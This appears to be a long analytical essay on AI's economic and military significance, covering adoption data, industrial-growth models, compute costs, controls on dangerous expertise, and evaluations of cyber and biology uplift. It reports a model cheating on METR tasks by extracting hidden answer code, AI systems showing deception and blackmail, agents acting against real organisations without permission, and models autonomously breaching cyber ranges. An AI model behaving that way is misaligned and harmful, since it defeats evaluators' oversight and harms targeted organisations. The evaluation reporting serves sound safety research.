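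Three cases cannot prove a theory this broad, and each has other explanations. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also contributed to Japan's stagnation. The theory is also more useful for predicting which countries will be rich in 2060 than which would win a war in 2030. Wars are fought over years with the weapons and factories that exist at the time, which is why Germany twice came close to defeating its neighbours even though it lost the long economic contest Ding describes.

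### How quickly companies are adopting AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread at a similar pace. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so a normal technology can be important. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan distinguishes three stages: inventing a method, using it in products, and the later spread of those products. Companies can release a product to everyone in a day, but people need time to change how they work and to learn its risks. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that adoption takes decades.

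In an August 2024 survey, for example, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. But most of them used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

More recent figures show AI spreading through American business, though most companies still do not use it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of companies used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and between 20 and 23 per cent expected to use it within six months. The trade publication TechInformed, reporting on a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, gives a figure of just over 21 per cent for the second quarter of 2026.

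These percentages count every company equally, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18 per cent of companies used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 per cent when larger employers are given more weight. Use is higher among individuals. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41 per cent of respondents to another survey were using generative AI for work in November 2025.

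It is harder to say how fast the share is growing. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its survey question from whether a company used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Part of any rise across that date comes from the broader question. Allen finds that adoption, measured by the old question alone, grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025. Companies' forecasts have also been too high at times. In the third quarter of 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14 per cent.

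Companies' use of AI has grown quickly, rising 68 per cent in a year and reaching a fifth of companies within four years of ChatGPT's release. But the Census question counts a company as a user even if only one employee drafts letters with a chatbot. It cannot measure the deeper change that Narayanan and Kapoor's claim concerns, which is more like rebuilding a factory around electric motors.

### Whether AI is a normal technology

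*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes both their evidence and their conclusion. They had argued that generative AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer, after adjusting for how little people used it and how much a computer cost. The reply argues that smartphones, search engines and social media are better comparisons, and those took off within years. Surveys of adults also miss companies that build AI into their own software, and probably miss the heaviest individual users.

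Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that social media recommendation systems still need about a million lines of hand-written code around the AI model. The critic counters that by 2026 Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had written about 90 per cent of its own code. This is good evidence that people overestimated how long the surrounding work would need human programmers. It is weaker evidence about hospitals or power stations, where mistakes can have serious consequences and organisations change slowly.

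The critic's more important objection is that slow adoption reflects the institutions adopting a technology and doesn't make the technology normal. The critic concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But earlier machines helped people who still did the thinking, and AI may eventually do the thinking too. That change would have no precedent in the history of electricity, even if it happened slowly.

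Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people also become more capable when they use AI, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people working with it. Chess is a difficult case for this argument. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, long maintained that a person and a computer together would beat the computer alone, but the critic says that by about 2013 the person no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the importance of speed in chess, and think that in many other fields people already perform about as well as is possible given the role of chance. The critic replies that predicting the shape of proteins doesn't depend on speed, yet people had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent.

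The industrial comparison depends on whether people remain necessary. Throughout industrial history, a country could build more machines but could not manufacture workers to run them.

### The industrial explosion

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, supposes that AI can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost and that no other new technology appears. He argues that this AI could also operate robots, which have been limited more by poor control than by a lack of strength or precision. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces work worth $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of running day and night.

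To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and American military planners later used them to study how quickly industry could prepare for war. Binder combines them with tables of the machines and buildings each industry owns, then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together, with each making enough for the others to grow.

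Today Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no workers to staff them. If robots staffed the factories, most output could go into building more factories and robots. Using the 2017 tables for 402 American industries, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. His technical series, *The AI industrial explosion*, gives a growth rate of 0.788 a year with factories working at an emergency pace, which means output would double in about 10.6 months (ln 2 / 0.788 years).

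Under less favourable assumptions, growth would be slower but would continue. Output would double every 20 months if people consumed half of it. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years. The doubling time would be slightly more than two years if robots and computing each cost ten times as much and factories ran no more intensively than they do now.

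These rates apply to an economy already reorganised around building machines. Binder expects the transition to take several years, because there are few autonomous robots today and the tools for making them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

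Chips are a plausible bottleneck. Readers of *The AI industrial explosion* objected that chip factories are extremely complex and slow to build, and that the machines for printing the most advanced chips could be especially hard to make in larger numbers. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital his economy needs, so it could spend heavily on making more of them. But he admitted that he had not examined the question in detail and that his industry categories might hide the problem. This gap is serious because the few suppliers that make chips a convenient target for export controls would also have to expand in step with the rest of the economy.

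In an interview with Patel, Tamay Besiroglu, who has worked on forecasting AI, objected to the phrase "intelligence explosion". He argued that calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion" would be just as misleading, because growth in that period also required changes in farming, transport, law, finance and where people lived. Besiroglu still expects explosive growth eventually, but his co-founder Ege Erdil estimated that AI able to do all remote work would arrive around 2045.

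Other models produce much smaller effects. A RAND study that simulates the years 2025 to 2045 suggests that embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but far short of doubling every year. Binder says that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and he accepts that they may be right. He also says that present systems are not close to full automation and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

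### How a small lead could grow

Suppose two countries' automated industries start at the same size and double their output every T years. If one starts L years before the other, it will produce 2^(L/T) times as much once both are growing. In Binder's example, output doubles every year, so a two-year lead gives 2^2, or four times the production. If output doubles every 25 years, the same lead gives 2^0.08 times the production, or about 6 per cent more.

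This ratio stays fixed as long as both countries keep the same doubling time, even though the absolute gap grows. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* explains that the leader pulls further ahead in relative terms only if growth speeds up. The table shows both cases for a lead of one year. In the accelerating case, the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. These rates are invented for illustration.

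| Months since the leader started | Leader's output relative to the follower's, steady doubling | Leader's output relative to the follower's, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 36 | 2.0 | 5.3 |

Forethought argues that if the acceleration lasted long enough, the leading country could produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output. It could then gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. A RAND report uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead that becomes lasting because better AI, wider use and reinvestment reinforce one another.

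However, the follower might learn from the leader. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* concludes that one country could do so only if it tried hard to, and that keeping its technology from spreading would take a large, coordinated effort. A commenter on the paper disagrees, arguing that spies and departing employees work at human speed, so if research in the leading country moved a hundred times faster than normal, stolen secrets would be out of date before anyone could use them. That may be true of designs, but the leader would still need months or years to build factories.

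A country's existing industry also affects whether it can catch up. If output doubles every year, a country that starts a year late but with twice as many factories is level with the leader. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to artificial general intelligence and still become industrially dominant. A government that considered only who trained the best model would miss this possibility.

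An industrial explosion would undermine the relaxed policy that Tabarrok and Patel draw from the comparison. Guarding a bomber's blueprints is little help against a rival that can build a hundred times as many ordinary aircraft. Patel has also said he would change his mind about private control if one company had an insurmountable lead. But factories and power stations are large enough for rival governments to see by satellite, and Binder expects their output to take several years to double. Those governments would have time to start their own build-out, bargain or threaten force.

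## AI compared with human capital

An automated economy like Binder's could grow quickly because the supply of workers would no longer limit it. People who compare AI with human capital treat a model as a new kind of skilled worker. The policy implications depend on how far models share the features that make skilled people hard to own, copy and command.

### Skill as a form of capital

Capital usually means things like steel plants and company shares, which bring in income over long periods. Around 1960, economists including Theodore Schultz and Gary Becker began to count some spending on people as capital too. In *Human Capital Revisited*, Becker (1994) gives the examples of schooling, a computer course, medical care and lectures on punctuality, which can raise a person's earnings or improve their health for much of their life. Schultz proposed that differences in wages mainly reflect such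 investments, and he included looking for a job and moving to another place among them. In *The Age of Human Capital*, Becker cites studies that put human capital at over 70 per cent of all capital in the United States.

Economists call this capital human because people cannot part with their knowledge and skills as they can with their money or property, as Becker's encyclopedia entry on Econlib explains. Becker's example was Hong Kong before its handover to China in 1997. Residents who feared Chinese policies could sell some of their local property and buy foreign shares without moving. Computer experts and senior managers could not move their skills abroad without going themselves, so they left in large numbers.

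Skill also takes time to build. Becker says a new dishwasher needs about an hour of training, while an engineer in a car plant needs several years. He cites a rough estimate by the economist Jacob Mincer that total investment in learning on the job may be almost as large as investment in education. An experienced engineer can teach a newcomer, but the engineer's skill can't be copied directly.

A government that wants skill usually has to hire people who have it. Becker asks whether a state that expropriates all capital should also take human capital and become the owner of its workers. Unless it uses slavery or conscription, a state has to offer skilled people enough to make them stay, and they can still object to their instructions.

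### What a model keeps and what it loses

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei uses the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" to summarise his longer description of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and works alone for hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

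In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027 and thinking ten times as fast as humans. They would do as much thinking as 500 million people at normal speed, roughly three times the American workforce.

Becker called skills human capital because they can't be separated from the person who has them. This doesn't apply to a model, whose skill is stored in a file. A company can own or sell that file, a thief can steal it, and a government can seize it without enslaving anyone. A developer can also send a model abroad while keeping it at home, whereas Hong Kong's engineers had to choose between staying and leaving.

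Building a model takes a long time. Copies can then be made quickly, but every copy lacks what new employees learn in their first months, such as which files matter and which customers need special care. A company has to supply this knowledge as part of the scaffolding, but once it has written the instructions for one copy, it can give them to all the others.

Ten thousand copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so an attacker who learns to deceive one can probably deceive the rest. This is less likely with ten thousand engineers, who had different teachers and make different mistakes. Amodei thinks that developers might train groups of copies for particular tasks, which would add some variety, but the groups would still share most of their training.

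Whether a model can refuse is less clear. Present models turn down many requests because developers trained them to, and anyone who holds the weights can cheaply train that behaviour away. An engineer who objects does so for personal reasons, and one who resigns takes their skill with them. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* warns that AI could give governments "extremely obedient employees", without the conscience that has sometimes led soldiers to refuse orders.

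Amodei calls his analogy imperfect because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien. He reports that AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating. If the geniuses simply followed instructions, they would be "a country of mercenaries", and terrorists could use them too. Most human workers fall between these extremes. They follow ordinary instructions but would not help their employer commit murder.

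### Compute as a wage

Someone who copies a model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay for the computers that run each copy, much as an employer pays wages. This running cost helps to answer Patel's question about why China and America could not both have a country of geniuses. They could if both had the weights, but the number of geniuses in each would depend on its chips and electricity.

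A human wage partly repays years of learning, so a surgeon earns more than a hospital porter. A copy of a model costs about the same to run whether its user asks about surgery or cleaning. The payment for running it goes to the owners of chips and power stations, and often to the developer. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of ten each year.

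OpenAI's spending on its own AI agents has nevertheless risen because its researchers use them more. The Russian technology site iXBT reports the company's figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September. For the most active tenth of staff, it was about $23,000. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. If that figure is also for the median researcher, an agent costs about $420 for eight hours, or a little over $50 an hour. OpenAI's own costs may be lower than its prices.

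Whether $50 an hour is cheap depends on how much an agent gets done. OpenAI asked 101 research employees what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of the people on their team, or 30 per cent of its compute. If a team's output is proportional to its size, six people with agents then do as much as ten without them. The agents add the equivalent of two-thirds of a researcher for each person, so an agent's working day is worth roughly an eighth of a researcher's. On these figures, AI labour equivalent to a researcher's day costs about $3,600. The calculation relies on employees' guesses and may mix averages with medians, but it suggests that AI labour at the frontier is still far from free.

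### Ten times the workers, the same factories

Even cheap workers need equipment and other resources to be productive. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He wants people to ask, in the same way, how much extra intelligence helps when everything else stays the same.

Economists study how labour affects output with a production function, a formula that gives output for any amount of capital and labour. A common one is Y = K^0.4 L^0.6, where Y is output, K is capital such as factories and machines, and L is labour. The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to capital and to workers in rich countries. If AI multiplies labour by ten while capital stays the same, output rises by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4.

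This formula assumes that firms can substitute workers for machines fairly easily. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 here: if wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 1 per cent more machines per worker. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would use only about half a per cent more. If the weights stay at 0.4 and 0.6, and K and L both start at 1, the formula becomes:

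Y = 1 / (0.4/K + 0.6/L)

Ten times the labour then gives 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2 times the output. Adding workers shrinks 0.6/L but does not change 0.4/K, so output can never exceed 1 / 0.4, or 2.5 times the starting level.

| Labour, with capital fixed | Output if elasticity is 1 | Output if elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 15.8 | 2.46 |
| Without limit | Without limit | Approaches 2.5 |

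Suppose one state has 100 units of labour, nearly all of it AI, and one unit of capital, while its rival has 10 units of labour and two of capital. If labour and capital substitute poorly for each other, the first state produces 2.5 units of output and the rival 3.8. If they substitute easily, the first state produces 15.8 and the rival 5.3. A state with many AI workers and few factories could therefore be far ahead or well behind, depending on the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which nobody has measured for advanced AI. Many estimates of this elasticity for human workers and ordinary machines are below 1, although economists disagree about them.

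In the less favourable case, once a state has ten times the labour, an extra worker adds less than 5 per cent of what one added at the start, so running another copy is worthwhile only if it costs less than 5 per cent of the original wage. With an elasticity of 1, the corresponding figure is about 40 per cent.

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, expects this kind of shortage in weapons development. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, he says that finely honed human intelligence is now the scarcest input at every stage, from the first idea to mass production. If AI made it abundant, laboratories, production lines and test ranges would become scarce instead. He wants the United States to build factories that can switch quickly between designs, and to order steady quantities of cheap, short-lived equipment so that manufacturers have a reason to keep the capacity.

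Amodei is more optimistic about research. He thinks many more talented researchers could speed up the major discoveries in biology tenfold or more. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but he says they took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. They lacked the idea rather than a bigger laboratory. But he also lists things that intelligence can't easily speed up, including cell growth, animal experiments and clinical trials. He expects these to limit progress heavily at first and then less as AI finds ways around them, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells.

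The number of factories does not stay fixed for long either, since AI workers can help build more. Binder's estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow apply to this later stage. The figures in the table apply to the first few years at most, and they are a poor guide to computer hacking, which needs little capital other than computers.

### Measuring AI in human working hours

The non-profit METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measures models in hours of skilled human work. It records how long people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes, but it fails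 half the tasks of that length, so it cannot simply replace a person for four hours.

Models have repeatedly become too capable for the test. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged set nearly saturated, meaning the best models failed too few tasks for it to measure them well.

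Cheating makes the results even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

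*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's updated results, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would be about ten times as long after a year.

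METR found much weaker results on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming but hard when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. Managers have a similar difficulty, since a worker who fails half the time can still be valuable if the work is quick to check, but much less so if checking takes as long as doing it.

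Jobs also include tasks that people leave out when they describe them. In the interview with Patel, Ege Erdil pointed out that people think of travel agents as booking flights and hotels, but booking takes up only a small part of their time. Automating it would leave most of the job to do.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's benchmark with real work inside AI companies. After adjusting for unclear or impossible assignments, Naam finds that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's earlier results and a general index of AI ability are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Part of the gap exists because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes much of the rest to the benchmark's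 use of tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

Becker noticed that employers want to know how somebody copes with factory discipline, customers and colleagues, but can learn little about that from success at school. Likewise, benchmarks are better evidence of whether models are becoming more capable than of whether they can already do a particular job.

### AI's share of research at the companies

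OpenAI's own records also show fast improvement from a lower level. According to the iXBT report, OpenAI's agents now complete, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. If METR's working-week figure refers to its usual 50 per cent success rate, agents perform well below that benchmark on real research at OpenAI.

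Success varies widely by kind of work. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of assignments to monitor model training and 72 per cent of technical questions, but in only 29 per cent of assignments to build environments for training and testing models and 25 per cent of those to write code for running models. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved, so the rise in success rates may not be due to better models alone.

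Specialists who worked on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra said that people still supplied most of the main ideas behind the models. Some who worked on the first stage of training said they developed some solutions with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one credited it with important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the agent at choosing which ideas to pursue, but was not at all sure how long this would last. For now the agents resemble capable junior staff, and people decide what is worth investigating.

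Anthropic has published less detail. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was producing much of the company's code and that some of the strongest engineers he knew handed over almost all their programming to it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, was based on unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors.

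According to Naam, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal index of model ability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI research assistance probably caused most of the acceleration, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. A company that buys more chips while giving its researchers better agents cannot easily tell how much each contributed, and outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning without the redacted evidence.

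### Controls on dangerous expertise

If AI is a supply of skill, how governments treat people with dangerous skills is a useful precedent. Governments do not regulate physics doctorates like weapons, as Horowitz and Kahn pointed out in AI Frontiers, but they have often tried to control particular skills in particular people.

In December 2006 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1737 against Iran's nuclear programme. Part of it called on all states to prevent specialised teaching or training of Iranian nationals in subjects that would contribute to sensitive nuclear work or to missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The Netherlands had reason to take this seriously, because the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had worked in the Dutch enrichment industry in the 1970s and taken centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. The Dutch government barred Iranians from certain master's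 courses and nuclear sites. Dutch courts ruled that this was discrimination, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2012.

The teaching restriction ended in January 2016 under the nuclear deal with Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of the UN sanctions in September 2025, although Russia and China dispute their validity. Iran kept enriching uranium while the restriction was first in force. It had its own universities, so a ban on teaching Iranians abroad could make training harder but not prevent it.

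The United Kingdom vets individual students and researchers. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which began in 2007, students from most countries need Foreign Office clearance before doing postgraduate work in certain sensitive sciences and branches of engineering. Citizens of the United States, the European Union, Japan and several other countries are exempt. Since 2021 the scheme has also covered many visiting researchers. Officials assess the applicant together with the proposed course or project, so the government can keep a particular student out of a missile laboratory without disrupting the rest of the university.

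American law controls the transfer of knowledge even when nobody leaves the country. A company that shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States may need a licence, because the law treats this as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. The rules exempt published information, ordinary university teaching and most basic research intended for publication. Separate rules cover military technical data, and in 2009 a court sentenced John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison for giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to data from an Air Force drone project.

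Governments have also paid experts to stay. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its weapons scientists received little or no pay, and Western officials feared that they would work for Iran, Iraq or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in 1994 and paid tens of thousands of scientists for civilian research.

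Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in such a country. Scientists with Western grants were less likely to consider it. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since survey answers may not predict who would accept a job. The money also did not always go to weapons scientists. In 2007 American government auditors examined a similar programme run by the Department of Energy and found that more than half the scientists on the projects they reviewed claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction.

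These cases support a narrower version of Horowitz and Kahn's argument. Governments don't restrict general education, but they do restrict teaching and technical help that bring someone closer to a weapon. They can do this because the skill stays with a person, who may need a visa, a supervisor or a salary. A company that runs a model on its own servers can copy part of the British approach by checking who its users are and what they ask for. If the weights are freely available, nobody has to apply for access, and a government cannot keep the skill out of the wrong hands by employing the person who has it.

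The American exemption for published information fits AI especially badly. Readers of a published physics paper still need years of study and laboratory work before they can use it to make a weapon. Published model weights can give them an assistant with the knowledge they would otherwise have to study for, though it may not give them the hands-on skill.

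## How much work lies between a model and a weapon

A published model may give its user expert knowledge but not laboratory skill, equipment or access to a target. By Tabarrok's test, the more an army must add to a model to make a weapon, the more AI resembles electricity rather than a bomb.

When Tabarrok wrote in 2024, the gap between a model and a finished product was wide even for ordinary programming. GPT-4 alone solved about 2 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software tasks. It solved between 14 and 23 per cent when a product called Devin supplied it with tools and a working procedure. Tabarrok concluded that a company could build something distinctive on a model it did not own, and he expected armies to do the same.

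How much a user must add to a model to do military harm matters less than how many people could add it. A rifle is useless without ammunition, but that doesn't reassure governments, because ammunition is easy to buy. Assessing a model therefore means asking both what a user would have to add and how many people could add it. The answers differ between computer networks, biology and conventional weapons.

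### Computer networks

Breaking into a company's network takes many steps in a row, so a model that can do each step separately may still fail to complete the whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack on its own. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

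In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These included results on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment. A third, much harder range, Zero Energy, followed in December.

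| Range | Reported | Model | Runs that finished the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
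| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A success rate of three in ten is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 per cent. But The Last Ones had no defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. On a monitored network, the first failure might prevent any further attempts. Both of the earlier ranges also started with the attacker already inside the network.

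This objection applies only partly to Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's adviser on computer security, helped to review the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route through it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that they had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 78 per cent, since 0.78^12 is roughly 0.05. But the older GPT-5.6 Sol never got through, so the improvement between generations is hard to doubt.

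AISI gave the models only a computer with standard hacking tools, a network connection and an objective, which is the most important detail for Tabarrok's test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. Tools are scaffolding, so the models were producing some of what Tabarrok expected armies to supply. They managed without better scaffolding or a human guide, though AISI thinks either could improve the results further.

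The attack was also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Engadget's headline figure of five hours is for the fastest run, which cost about $50.

An attacker outside a test would face several obstacles that were missing from AISI's test. AISI switched off the safeguards that make public versions of the models refuse such requests. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to respond, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. Unlike most companies' networks, the range was small and had no cloud services. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. A real attacker would first have to reach those systems,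 then evade the people monitoring the network or act before they could respond.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his remark that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. An army usually wants to get into particular systems, which may be very well defended, while a criminal can pick the weakest of thousands of companies. The simulation's lack of a security team therefore matters more for military use than for criminal use.

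Tests on real software support the same conclusion and show more clearly what models could not do. The security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, set models 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In a later Irregular evaluation, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used products, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). However, no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. Separately, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in their evaluations had acted against real organisations without permission.

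OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, in a post titled *Path to Astra*, before AISI published the Zero Energy results. Critical is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to grade dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. In the framework's 2025 version, a model could reach Critical by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. For one kind of task, such a model is close to the one that Tabarrok conceded would prove Aschenbrenner right.

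A company might exaggerate a model's danger to advertise its power. But the designation also had a drawback for OpenAI, which tightened its restrictions on GPT-6.2 until, by its own account, the model was less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

In cyber attacks, the last steps that Tabarrok wants governments to guard are hard to find. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that attack skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. A developer that trains a model to write better software for banks and hospitals therefore also makes it better at cyber attacks, without a separate military project that officials could restrict.

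So in this field the evidence favours the nuclear comparison, though only on the distance between product and weapon. Repeated failures against live defenders would change this conclusion. If the Astra models lost most of their attempts once a competent security team was watching, the ability to evade such a team, which a good intelligence agency has and most criminals lack, would be scarce scaffolding of the kind Tabarrok had in mind. AISI plans a new version of Zero Energy in which models start either outside or inside the network, which will test one of the missing steps.

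### Biology

Making a biological weapon requires laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with that kind of work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that developers add to block dangerous questions.

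The participants received no training except in safety and in using language models. They had to work out for themselves how to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus of a type not known to cause disease, and which materials to ask for. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

A gap of one person means very little. Completion was also so rare that, if AI had doubled the true rate, a trial this small would probably have failed to detect it.

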